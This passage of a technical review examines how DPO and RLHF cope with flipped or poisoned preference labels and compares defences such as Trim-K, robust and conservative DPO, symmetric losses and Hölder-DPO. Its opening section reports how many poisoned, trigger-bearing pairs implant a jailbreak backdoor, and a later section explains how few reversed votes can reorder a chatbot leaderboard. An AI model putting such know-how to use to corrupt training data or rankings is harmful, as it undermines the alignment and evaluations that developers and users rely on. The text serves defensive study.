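*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that altering 0.5 percent of the data affected the reward model, but the effect survived policy training only when about 5 percent was altered. DPO has no separate reward model, so it might lack whatever protection training in two stages provides. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that altering 0.5 percent of the data, or about 212 pairs, was enough to make DPO-trained models produce harmful answers to prompts with a trigger. The paper contrasts this with earlier work on PPO, which needed at least 4 percent.

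But the 0.5 percent figure is for pairs selected for their effect. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO also needed 4 to 5 percent. The table shows GPT-4's ratings of how harmful Llama 2 7B's answers were after five passes over the data, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Share of data altered | Randomly chosen pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
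| 4% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.3 |

The choice of pairs could therefore explain most of the gap between 0.5 and 4 percent. A fair comparison would test each training method against pairs chosen equally well for it.

Without a trigger, the attack was much harder. Altering a selected 25 percent of the pairs had about the same effect as altering a random 50 percent, and both had less effect than random alterations with a trigger. This fits the fact that corrupted labels must outweigh honest labels on the same prompts to make a model harmful on all prompts, while prompts with the trigger have no honest labels.

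Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a smaller β made DPO more vulnerable to these attacks, whereas Gao, Alon and Metzler found that a larger β did not reduce the damage from random flips. The results are compatible because random flips mainly weaken what the model learns, while the attacks move the model towards behaviour far from the reference policy. A larger β limits both this shift and what the model can learn from correct labels.

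Changing the DPO loss helped little. Fu and colleagues compared five losses on Llama-2-7B and found that the altered data lowered the targeted quality by 30 points under DPO, 23 under IPO and 28 to 29 under the others, including one designed to correct for random flips. IPO had the smallest drop, but it also changed the model's behaviour most when the trigger was absent, so it is not clearly safer.

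*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical bounds on how many preference pairs an attacker must add to bring the trained policy within a set distance of a target policy. With a reward model and a KL penalty, the number depends on the penalty's strength, β, and on how far the target is from the reference policy. With DPO, it depends on the squared sizes of the two policies' parameters and on how much data the learner already has. Nika and colleagues conclude that the further the target is from the reference policy, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the reference, compared with a reward-model pipeline.

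If this holds in practice, DPO may be harder to push towards an extreme policy, which is the opposite of what the figures of 0.5 and 4 percent suggest. However, the theory assumes simple linear models and an attacker who knows the whole environment and can produce any pair. Its version of DPO also includes a penalty that standard DPO lacks, for moving the parameters away from the reference. The theory measures how hard it is to impose an entire policy, while the experiments changed one behaviour when a trigger was present. The evidence so far doesn't establish which method is more vulnerable.

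### When the exact order matters

Guo (2026) claims in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that preference learning has a phase transition at any nonzero amount of adversarial error. The theorem concerns n items whose true rewards are at least Δ apart. The misspecification γ is the largest gap between the true preference probabilities and those of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. If γ is zero, the number of comparisons needed is of order n log n/Δ². According to the theorem, this number jumps to at least order n²/γ² if γ is greater than zero.

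The learner must put all n − 1 neighbouring pairs in the right order with probability at least two thirds, using pairs drawn uniformly at random and facing the worst adversary that γ allows. This is far more than a useful reward model needs. If a model ranked 500 items correctly except that it swapped the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, it would fail the requirement but still order 99.8 percent of all pairs correctly.

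Guo claims a jump only in the growth rate as n goes to infinity, not a sharp change in behaviour for a list of fixed length. Guo adds that choosing which pairs to compare, instead of drawing them at random, can restore the lower number of comparisons, and that the theorem doesn't imply DPO or reward-model training is useless when γ is above zero. In Guo's experiments, a misspecification of 1 percent raised the number of comparisons from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 items, and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500. Guo notes in the captions that measurements at nonzero γ cannot confirm a jump at zero, and that the simulated adversary was milder than the worst case.

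The formula looks doubtful because it implies that the task gets easier as the misspecification grows, with γ = 10 percent needing only a hundredth of the comparisons that γ = 1 percent does. The steps in the proof sketch multiply out to n²γ²/Δ² instead, which approaches zero as γ does and so contains no jump.

A literal jump is also impossible for a fixed list. For 500 items and Δ = 0.05, n log n/Δ² is about 1.2 million comparisons. If γ is one in a billion, the misspecification has about a 0.1 percent chance of changing even one of those labels, so a learner that succeeds on clean data would succeed almost as often with these labels. The theorem is therefore only weak evidence that a tiny amount of corruption breaks preference learning.

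Leaderboards depend on exact order, at least near the top. Websites such as Chatbot Arena fit a Bradley-Terry model to people's votes between pairs of chatbots and rank the chatbots by the resulting scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing a few votes can change which chatbots rank highest. It defines a leaderboard as top-k robust at level α if removing a share α of the votes, however chosen, cannot change which chatbots are in the top k.

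Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so the check uses an approximation to find a set whose removal seems likely to change the top k, removes it and fits the ranking again. If the top k changes, the leaderboard is certainly fragile to the removal of that many votes, but if it doesn't, removing a different set of the same size might still have changed it.

Close rankings are fragile because a small lead rests on few votes. Suppose two chatbots have met 1,000 times and the leader has won 505. Removing 11 of its wins puts the other chatbot ahead, 495 to 494. Reversing votes is about twice as effective, because each reversal takes a win from one chatbot and gives it to the other, so six reversals are enough. On a leaderboard with 100,000 votes, 11 removals are 0.011 percent of the votes and six reversals are 0.006 percent. If the leader had won 700 of the 1,000 contests, putting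 the other chatbot ahead would take 401 removals.

There was little evidence for the original order. Between two equally good chatbots, chance alone moves the number of wins by about 16 either way, three times the leader's surplus of five. A reversal at the top of a leaderboard may therefore show only that the two chatbots are about equally good, though it may matter a great deal to the companies involved. Similarly, a reward model loses almost nothing when it swaps two answers of nearly equal quality.

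### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

Most defences look for labels that seem wrong. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that ignores the labels and removes the pairs that could do the most harm if their labels were flipped. The defence relies on a property of DPO with log-linear policies, in which each answer has a fixed list of features and the policy learns one weight per feature.

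Let v be the features of the answer marked better minus those of the other answer, and let p be the probability the model currently gives to the label. The pair's gradient is −β(1 − p)v, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Flipping the label changes the gradient to βpv, a difference of βv whatever p is. For example, the gradient changes from −0.1βv to 0.9βv when p is 0.9, and from −0.5βv to 0.5βv when p is 0.5.

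The size of this shift, β times the length of v, is the pair's impact score. A defender can calculate it before training. The defender doesn't need to know whether the label is correct, because reversing the label changes the sign of v but not its length. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of flips the defender expects. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives those K less weight, with the highest-scoring pairs getting the least.

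With N pairs in total, and s the highest score among those that remain, the gradient under attack differs from the clean gradient by at most

cost of removing K pairs + K · s/(N − K)

The first term accounts for the harm done by discarding data, and the paper bounds it by (K · s + the sum of the K highest scores)/N. The second term covers flips that remain after the removal.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 2 and the rest have a score of 0.2. In plain DPO, 100 flips can shift the gradient by up to 0.2. After trimming, they can shift it by at most 0.022, but the bound on the harm from removing pairs is 0.22. The total, 0.242, is higher than the 0.2 for plain DPO. This is always the case, because the bound on the harm from removal already includes the largest shift an attack can cause in plain DPO. The actual harm from removal may be much lower, in which case trimming helps. Yang,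 Xu and Lai acknowledge that their guarantee does not rank the methods.

They tested the defence on 160,000 pairs from SHP, with fixed text features and 30 percent of the labels flipped. The table shows how far each trained policy is from one trained by plain DPO on clean labels, measured as a KL divergence over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Lower is better. Three of the rows include a penalty on moving the weights away from those of the reference policy.

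| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

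Trim-K did best when the flips fell on exactly the pairs it removes. Against flips aimed at a target policy, it did worse than no defence. Only 42 percent of those flips were among the 48,000 pairs it removed, so it discarded more correct labels than wrong ones. About a quarter of the labels it kept were flipped.

Adding the penalty fixed this, but most of the improvement came from the penalty itself. The penalty alone reduced the distance to the clean policy from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming lowered it only slightly further, to 0.118. The correction for random flips worked best against random flips but worst against targeted ones, where it ended up nearly four times as far from the clean policy as plain DPO.

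Each defence does some harm when there is no attack. When the defender expected 30 percent flips but all the labels were correct, Trim-K ended up 0.018 from the clean policy and Soft-Trim-K 0.007. The penalty alone ended up 0.069 away, farther than plain DPO did with 30 percent random flips. In smaller tests on SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the versions with a penalty did better than plain DPO when targeted flips made up 20 or 30 percent of the data, but worse at 5 percent. An attack on a real dataset would probably be closer to 5 percent than to 30, so the defence could easily do more harm than the attack.

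K is also hard to choose. With a true flip rate of 20 percent, Trim-K without the penalty generally did worse the more pairs it removed. When the researchers used a clean policy to choose the best K, which a real defender could not do, they nearly always chose to remove nothing.

The theory does not extend to full language models. In a neural network, the shift caused by flipping a label depends on the current weights, so the impact scores change during training. In a preliminary test with a very small network, combining trimming with the penalty still beat the penalty alone, by 0.115 to 0.141, and recalculating the scores during training helped slightly more.

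All these distances are averages over many prompts, so a change confined to one rare subject would barely affect them. The guarantee is also weak for rare subjects, because it turns a limit on the gradient into a limit on the weights by dividing by how strongly the data constrain the least-constrained combination of features. The data only weakly constrain a feature that appears in 1 percent of pairs, so a small shift in the gradient can reverse what the model learns about it.

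## Losses built for random flips

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, robust DPO was the best correction against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. It adjusts the DPO loss using an estimate of the flip rate. An older method, conservative DPO, uses the same estimate but adjusts the loss in the opposite direction. Symmetric losses need no estimate, because random flips don't change which policy minimises them.

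Below, m is the model's margin in favour of the recorded label, so it is negative when the model scores the other response higher. The usual loss is L(m) = −log σ(m). The adjusted losses are easy to compare because L(−m) = L(m) + m for every m.

### Conservative DPO

If each label flips with probability ε, the recorded label should appear with probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). The negative logarithm of this probability is a natural loss for flipped data. Because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, this loss is at most

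(1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m)

Conservative DPO minimises this upper limit. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the method this way and credit it to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. Conservative DPO is the same as label smoothing, which trains the model to give the recorded winner a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. Wang and colleagues used the same loss for reward models.

By the identity above, the conservative loss equals L(m) + εm, so it charges ε for each unit of margin. The push from a label is 1 − σ(m) − ε, which reaches zero at

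m = log((1 − ε)/ε)

This target margin is 2.2 at a flip rate of 10 percent and 0.85 at 30 percent. Above the target, the loss pushes the margin back down. A model that memorises a flipped label therefore stops at a moderate margin in the wrong direction, while under plain DPO that margin can keep growing.

Conservative DPO does not remove the bias that flips cause, because smoothing the labels has, on average, the same effect as flipping them a second time at the same rate. In the earlier example, with a 90 percent preference and 30 percent flips, plain DPO learns a preference of 66 percent and conservative DPO learns 56 percent. The margin is 2.20 with clean labels, 0.66 under plain DPO and 0.26 under conservative DPO. Flipping and smoothing each shrink the preference's distance from 50 percent to 0.4 of its size, so together they leave 0.16 of it. Plain DPO would retain the same fraction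 at a flip rate of 42 percent, though smoothing adds no further randomness.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss f that equals the clean loss once it is averaged over the flips. It has to satisfy two equations, one for each direction of the true preference:

(1 − ε) · f(m) + ε · f(−m) = L(m)

(1 − ε) · f(−m) + ε · f(m) = L(−m)

Solving them gives the robust DPO loss:

f(m) = [(1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

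At a margin of 1, for example, L is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a flipped one. With ε = 30 percent, robust DPO changes these to −0.44 and 2.06. Since 70 percent of the labels are correct, the average is 0.7 × (−0.44) + 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.31, which is the original loss for a correct label. The same correction works for other losses and for reward models.

The table gives the weights on the two terms and the standard deviation that flips add to the loss on a pair whose true margin is 1.

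| Flip rate | Weight on L(m) | Weight on L(−m) | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 2.4 |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 5.0 |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 25 |

When the flip rate ε is near one half, the loss is still right on average, but its individual values vary enormously because each is the small difference between two large numbers. Chowdhury and colleagues show that multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε keeps its variance bounded. This leaves the best policy unchanged but shrinks the differences between policies by the same factor, so good policies are no easier to tell from bad ones.

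When the flip rate ε is exactly one half, the formula divides by zero. Multiplying by 1 − 2ε avoids this but leaves a loss of −m/2, which averages to zero for every policy.

A biased loss can still give the right answer. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the negative logarithm of (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), a loss that conservative DPO only approximates. Its average over flips differs from the clean loss, but they prove that both have the same minimiser when the flip probabilities are correct.

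### A wrong rate, and a loss with no floor

The theory assumes that the developer knows the flip rate. If the true rate is ε and the developer assumes a, then with plenty of data robust DPO learns the probability

½ + (P − ½) · (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2a)

Suppose the true preference P is 90 percent and the true flip rate is 20 percent. Assuming a flip rate of 10 percent gives a learned preference of 80 percent, which is closer to P than plain DPO's 74 percent. Assuming 30 percent gives 110 percent, which is impossible, so the loss has no minimum and training keeps raising the margin. This happens whenever an answer's share of wins in its recorded comparisons exceeds 1 − a, where a is the assumed flip rate. Assuming too high a rate is therefore riskier than assuming one that is too low.

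When each pair has only one label, the recorded winner has won every comparison of that pair, so the same problem arises even when the assumed rate is right. The robust loss equals L(m) − m · ε/(1 − 2ε), which has no lower bound. For a single label, the size of its gradient with respect to m never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.75 at a flip rate of 30 percent.

At a margin of 3, a correct label pushes the model with a strength of 0.80, and a flipped label pushes it in the opposite direction with a strength of 1.70. Across many similar pairs, these pushes nearly cancel, leaving a net push of 0.05, the same as clean labels would give. If the model can instead fit each pair separately, both kinds of label keep pushing and it memorises the flipped labels too. The loss is unbiased for any policy fixed in advance, but not for one fitted to the particular flips in its training data.

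Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the assumed flip rate by validation. For HH-RLHF, they tried rates from 10 to 40 percent and got the best test accuracy at 10. This is weak evidence about the true rate, because accuracy depends only on the order of the answers, while the assumed rate mainly changes the size of the margins.

### The error bound and the first tests

The paper's theorem limits how far the learned policy weights can be from the best ones. For a log-linear policy and data that cover all its features, the distance is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

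C / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

Here d is the number of weights, n is the number of pairs, C is a constant and γ is a lower limit on the slope of the logistic function over the allowed margins. The theorem assumes a known flip rate, independent flips, Bradley-Terry preferences, and bounded features and weights. To turn the result into a limit on lost reward, the paper also assumes that the starting policy covers every feature.

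The bound gets much looser as the limit on the policy's scores rises. With β = 0.1 and a limit of 10 in absolute value, 1/(γβ) is about 570, and with a limit of 20 it is nearly 30,000. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink with more data. Since the theorem gives no lower limit on plain DPO's error, it doesn't prove that robust DPO is better.

The first experiment favoured robust DPO. The researchers trained GPT-2-large on 10,000 preference pairs to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards, flipped 40 percent of the labels and gave robust DPO the true flip rate. After 1,000 steps, its average reward was 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. Plain DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. When the researchers instead trained a reward model and used PPO, the conservative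 loss helped, unlike with DPO, and raised the average from 0.78 to 0.87. The robust loss raised it to 0.94.

On HH-RLHF, without added flips, the gains were smaller. Robust DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model's win rate 51 percent above the starting policy's, compared with 46 percent for plain DPO and 39 percent for conservative DPO.

### Symmetric losses

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every z. The logistic loss isn't symmetric, but the sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = σ(−z), is, with K = 1. When a share ε of labels flips at random, the average loss on a pair with true margin z is

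(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · ℓ(−z) = (1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · (K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(z) + εK

When the flip rate is below one half, this is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so any policy that has a lower loss than another on clean labels also has a lower loss on flipped labels. The proof makes no assumptions about the model and doesn't require knowing ε. Nishimori and colleagues use this result in SymPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric one. They extend the guarantee to error rates that depend on the order of the two answers, using the averaging lemma described earlier.

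The symmetry that gives this protection also means that any loss that curves is non-convex. A convex loss, whose curve never bends downwards, is easier to minimise because it has no false minima in the margin. If ℓ is convex, K − ℓ(−z) is concave, and for a symmetric loss the two are equal. Only a straight line is both convex and concave. The straight-line version, 1 − z, is the unhinged loss, which has no lower limit.

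The sigmoid loss also has weak gradients when the margin is far from zero. Its gradient magnitude is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which peaks at 0.25 when the margin is zero and falls to 0.045 at a margin of −3, where the logistic loss has a gradient magnitude of 0.95. A flipped label on an easy pair therefore does little damage, but a correct label also does little to correct a model that is confidently wrong. This is less of a problem at the start of DPO training, when every margin is zero and the gradient is at its peak.

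Finally, symmetric losses do not recover the scale of the reward. If an answer wins more than half of its comparisons, the sigmoid loss on that pair keeps falling however large the margin gets, whether the answer wins 51 or 99 percent of the time. In DPO, the margin also sets how far the policy moves from its reference, so the loss puts no limit on that movement, which in practice stops when training ends.

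Losing the scale can also mean losing part of the ranking. In the earlier example with answers W, X, Y and Z, flips made the logistic loss rank Y above Z, although Z was better. Robust DPO with the right rate would restore the correct order, because it recovers the clean margins. The sigmoid loss would not, because even from clean labels it recovers only that X beats W, Y beats X and Z beats W, which leaves the order of Y and Z open.

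### Long and Servedio's result and its scope

Long and Servedio's theorem, introduced earlier, shows that random flips can reduce a linear model to guessing on some datasets. Symmetric losses prevent this kind of failure. Long and Servedio proved the theorem for boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simple rules. It covers convex losses that level off at zero as the margin grows, including the logistic loss.

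In the earlier example with two features and four kinds of pair, the model trained with the logistic loss ordered only half of the pairs correctly. With enough data, the same model trained from zero weights with the sigmoid loss orders all four kinds correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to Robust DPO either, because its loss doesn't level off at zero.

The theorem shows that such datasets exist, not that they are common, and its proof constructs a different one for each loss and flip rate. It also applies to weighted sums of fixed rules, not to neural networks, which can learn new features. The result is a reason to test symmetric losses on language models, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much they would help.

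### What Nishimori and colleagues found

They first trained small reward models for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit is better. They drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so about 9 percent were wrong before any flips, according to a calculation. The ramp loss in the table is a straight line in the middle and flat at both ends. The last column gives calculated values for a learner that treats every label as correct.

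| Flip rate | Logistic | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid | Learner that trusts each single label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 91% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 83% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 75% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 67% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 58% |

The logistic column nearly matches the last one, which suggests that the model had memorised its labels after 100 passes. The sigmoid and ramp losses did much better, by more than 14 points at a flip rate of 30 percent.

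The language-model experiment, whose DPO results appeared earlier, used one pass over 20,000 pairs. Conservative and robust DPO were given the true flip rate. The first table gives win rates on HH-RLHF, with standard deviations. The *ROPO* row uses only that method's loss, a mixture that weights the sigmoid loss 14 times as heavily as the logistic loss.

| Loss | 0% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
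| Plain DPO | 84.5 ± 1.4 | 81.8 ± 1.4 | 81.5 ± 1.3 | 79.6 ± 1.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 ± 1.3 | 80.8 ± 1.8 | 80.6 ± 1.2 | 79.7 ± 1.5 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 ± 1.4 | 81.6 ± 1.4 | 81.0 ± 1.1 | 79.7 ± 1.5 |
| *ROPO* loss | 86.3 ± 0.8 | 83.6 ± 1.1 | 82.8 ± 1.2 | 81.2 ± 1.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 ± 1.1 | 85.1 ± 1.3 | 82.4 ± 2.2 | 79.7 ± 1.6 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 84.4 ± 1.5 | 83.9 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.4 |

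The second gives the same results for UltraFeedback.

| Loss | 0% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 1.0 | 57.0 ± 1.0 | 55.5 ± 1.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 60.2 ± 1.5 | 56.8 ± 1.1 | 55.4 ± 0.9 | 54.4 ± 1.1 |
| Robust DPO | 60.4 ± 1.4 | 58.1 ± 1.3 | 56.6 ± 1.3 | 55.2 ± 1.3 |
| *ROPO* loss | 62.9 ± 1.9 | 62.8 ± 1.0 | 61.0 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 0.9 |
| Ramp | 61.2 ± 1.3 | 62.1 ± 1.7 | 60.6 ± 1.4 | 59.5 ± 1.3 |
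| Sigmoid | 63.3 ± 1.0 | 63.5 ± 1.4 | 62.8 ± 1.1 | 60.7 ± 1.3 |

Conservative and robust DPO were never clearly better than plain DPO. The sigmoid loss did better on both datasets, but about half of its advantage was present without injected flips. On HH-RLHF, it led plain DPO by 1.3 points with no flips and by 2.5 points with 40 percent of labels flipped. On UltraFeedback, the lead grew from 3.0 to 5.2 points. Resistance to the injected flips accounts for only one or two points of the lead. The rest could come from resistance to noise already in the datasets or from another benefit of the loss.

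The standard deviations cover ten rounds of sampling answers, not repeated training runs. They show how reliably one trained policy beats another, but not whether the same loss would win again if both policies were retrained.

The robust DPO row is also uncertain because the paper's appendix prints that loss with the wrong sign on its second term, which makes it conservative DPO multiplied by a constant. This may be only a misprint, since the appendix also swaps the two weights of conservative DPO, and the experiments clearly did not use that version. Training on it would have reversed the preferences at a flip rate of zero.

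### Why the gains are small

In October 2026, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tested both corrections again by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Each setting had three training runs, and both methods were given the true flip rate. The table shows win rates against DPO trained for two passes on unflipped labels, so 50 means the two models are equally good.

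| Training | Loss | 10% flips | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | Plain DPO | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| One pass | Robust DPO | 34.1 | 30.1 | 26.8 |
| One pass | Conservative DPO | 32.7 | 29.5 | 25.7 |
| Two passes | Plain DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Two passes | Robust DPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Two passes | Conservative DPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |

Robust DPO gained almost nothing after one training pass, as in Nishimori and colleagues' experiment, but gained 3.5 to 5.5 points after two. Those gains made up for most of the damage when 10 percent of labels were flipped, but only about a third of it when 30 percent were. Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO throughout.

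The losses are so similar early on because, while margins are close to zero, their gradients differ only by a constant factor. Each label's gradient has a weight of about 0.5 under plain DPO. At a flip rate of 30 percent, the weight is 0.2 under conservative DPO and 1.25 under robust DPO. The optimisers usually used to train language models largely cancel such constants. This experiment used β = 0.01, so a margin of 1 requires a difference of 100 between the two answers' log-ratios, and margins probably stayed small for much of the first pass.

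Even after longer training, robust DPO mostly corrects the size of the margins, which doesn't affect accuracy. In the same paper's simulations of a linear model, averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40 percent, robust DPO reduced the relative error in the learned weights from 0.63 to 0.41, but the angle between the learned and true weights stayed at 0.38 radians. The features were normally distributed, so random flips shortened the learned weights but didn't change their direction on average, and only the direction affects the ranking. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from a clean policy, which depends on scale, and found that robust DPO cut plain DPO's error by three quarters.

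The language-model results fit this explanation. After two passes, averaged over the three flip rates, conservative DPO ordered 66.2 percent of clean test pairs correctly, plain DPO 65.2 percent and robust DPO 64.6 percent. Their win rates were in the opposite order. Conservative DPO may have led to worse answers because it moved the policy less, and robust DPO to better ones because it moved the policy more. If so, plain DPO with larger steps or a smaller β might do as well as robust DPO. Comparing the losses with step size and β tuned separately at each flip rate would test this.

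Correcting for flips that aren't there can also do harm. With clean labels, the simulated relative error was 0.16 for plain DPO but 0.45 for robust DPO, whose assumed flip rate had to be chosen from a set of positive values. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared conservative with plain DPO on seven benchmarks for each of three language models, without adding flips. Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO in 18 of the 21 comparisons. The training set, UltraFeedback, already contains some label errors, but they are unlikely to be spread evenly over all pairs. When Xu and colleagues flipped 40 percent of UltraFeedback labels according to features of the pair, neither correction improved accuracy by more than about two points on any of three models.

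Neither of the 2026 papers tests the sigmoid loss on its own, so the evidence for it on language models still comes from one training setup with a single pass over the data. The digit experiment suggests that its advantage would grow with more passes, as models trained with the logistic loss begin to memorise flipped labels.

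## Losses that discount suspect pairs

Robust DPO and the symmetric losses treat every pair alike, so they cannot identify which labels are wrong. Several other methods discount, discard or reverse labels that strongly contradict a model trained on all the labels, since this can be a sign that a label is wrong. These methods work best when the flipped labels are on clear-cut pairs and the model already ranks most pairs correctly.

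### Bounded and redescending influence

The influence function measures how fast the fitted parameters change as contamination enters the data, and is defined as their derivative with respect to the contaminated share, evaluated at zero. The mean has unbounded influence because a single extreme value can move it by any amount, while the median's influence is bounded. An estimate that ignores distant values has redescending influence, which falls to zero once an added value is far enough away.

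For a model that minimises an average loss, a label's influence is proportional to its gradient. Plain DPO scales this gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. This weight is 0.73 at a margin of −1, 0.95 at −3 and 0.998 at −6. It never exceeds one, but it keeps rising as the margin becomes more negative. Multiplying the weight by p² gives 0.05, 0.002 and 0.000006 at the same margins, so the labels with the lowest probability have almost no effect.

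### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, derive such a factor from a different way of comparing the model with the data. DPO in effect minimises the KL divergence between the recorded preferences and the model's predictions. This charges −log p for each label, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Their method, Hölder-DPO, uses a divergence built from powers of p instead, and in practice minimises the average of

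loss = −(1 + γ) · p^γ + γ · p^(1+γ)

The constant γ is positive, and their main experiments set it to 2. In the theory, only the first term depends on the labels, so a flipped label's influence is DPO's gradient multiplied by p^γ. This influence redescends because DPO's gradient stays bounded while p^γ goes to zero as the model contradicts the label more strongly. The practical loss estimates the second term from the same pairs, which adds another factor of 1 − p but does not change the limit.

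At its default setting, γ = 2, Hölder-DPO has the loss −3p² + 2p³. The loss values for a label and its reverse always add up to −1 (for p = 0.9, they are −0.972 and −0.028), so the loss is symmetric. Random flips at a rate below one half therefore leave its best policy unchanged, for the reason given for the sigmoid loss. Good results with random flips may come from this symmetry, so they do not test the theory's other assumptions.

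The most important of these assumptions is that the true model assigns flipped labels a very low probability p, so that the average of p^γ over them is close to zero. On a pair where 95 percent of judges prefer one answer, a flipped label has p² = 0.0025, compared with 0.90 for a correct one. On a pair where judges split 60 to 40, the values are 0.16 and 0.36. The assumption therefore holds when judges largely agree but fails when they are closely split.

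Fujisawa and colleagues also rely on it to estimate the contaminated share. If flipped pairs contribute nothing, the data look like the clean distribution scaled down by 1 − ε, and fitting that scale reveals ε. Their estimator simplifies to

estimated share = 1 − average(p) · average(p^γ) / average(p^(1+γ))

The table applies this formula with γ = 2 to a model whose predictions exactly match the true preferences. Each unflipped label favours the answer most judges prefer, or either answer if the judges are evenly split.

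| Pairs | True flip rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All clear-cut (95 to 5) | 30% | 28% |
| All close (60 to 40) | 30% | 5% |
| Half clear-cut (95 to 5), half evenly split | 0% | 15% |

The estimator misses most flips on close pairs, and it mistakes a mixture of easy and hard pairs for contamination.

On film reviews, where the researchers had dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards, the estimated flip rate was accurate up to a true rate of 20 percent and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40 percent, the estimate was 24 percent with γ = 2 and 44 percent with γ = 8. Detection was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4's answers replace low-quality ones. The pairs in Golden HH are unusually clear-cut; Xu and colleagues found that plain DPO with a 1-billion-parameter model ordered 98.9 percent of the test pairs correctly.

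For HH-RLHF without added flips, the estimate was about 25 percent. Wang and colleagues' reward models ranked the same share of pairs against their labels, but this agreement is weak support for either figure, because pairs with answers of similar quality can inflate both. Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the pairs their method would remove and often found prompts that a model should refuse, with two answers that supplied the information. Neither answer is right, so a label on such a pair is hardly a mistake.

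On film reviews with 40 percent of preference labels flipped, Hölder-DPO still reached an average reward of 0.94, the highest of the methods tested. On a multilingual dialogue dataset with the same flip rate, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Hölder-DPO won 63 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent for plain DPO. Removing the suspect pairs from HH-RLHF improved the results of every method, and plain DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

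A redescending influence function does not by itself guarantee such results, because it describes only the effect of a very small amount of contamination. Suppose there is a single kind of pair and the model can set its margin freely. Under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 and plenty of labels, the best margin jumps from very large and positive at a flip rate of 49 percent to very large and negative at 51 percent, which the influence function at zero contamination does not show.

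### Dr. DPO and ROPO

Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced, replaces the average of DPO's loss with

loss = −β′ · log(average of p^(1/β′))

The loss multiplies each pair's gradient by p^(1/β′), where p is the pair's probability under the model, and divides by the average of p^(1/β′) over the data. In the paper's example, two pairs have log-probabilities of −0.1 and −1.0. At β′ = 0.1 the first pair gets a weight of 2 and the second almost none, while at β′ = 1 the weights are 1.42 and 0.58. The formula gives the reweighting most favourable to the model, although the paper describes it as preparing for the worst case.

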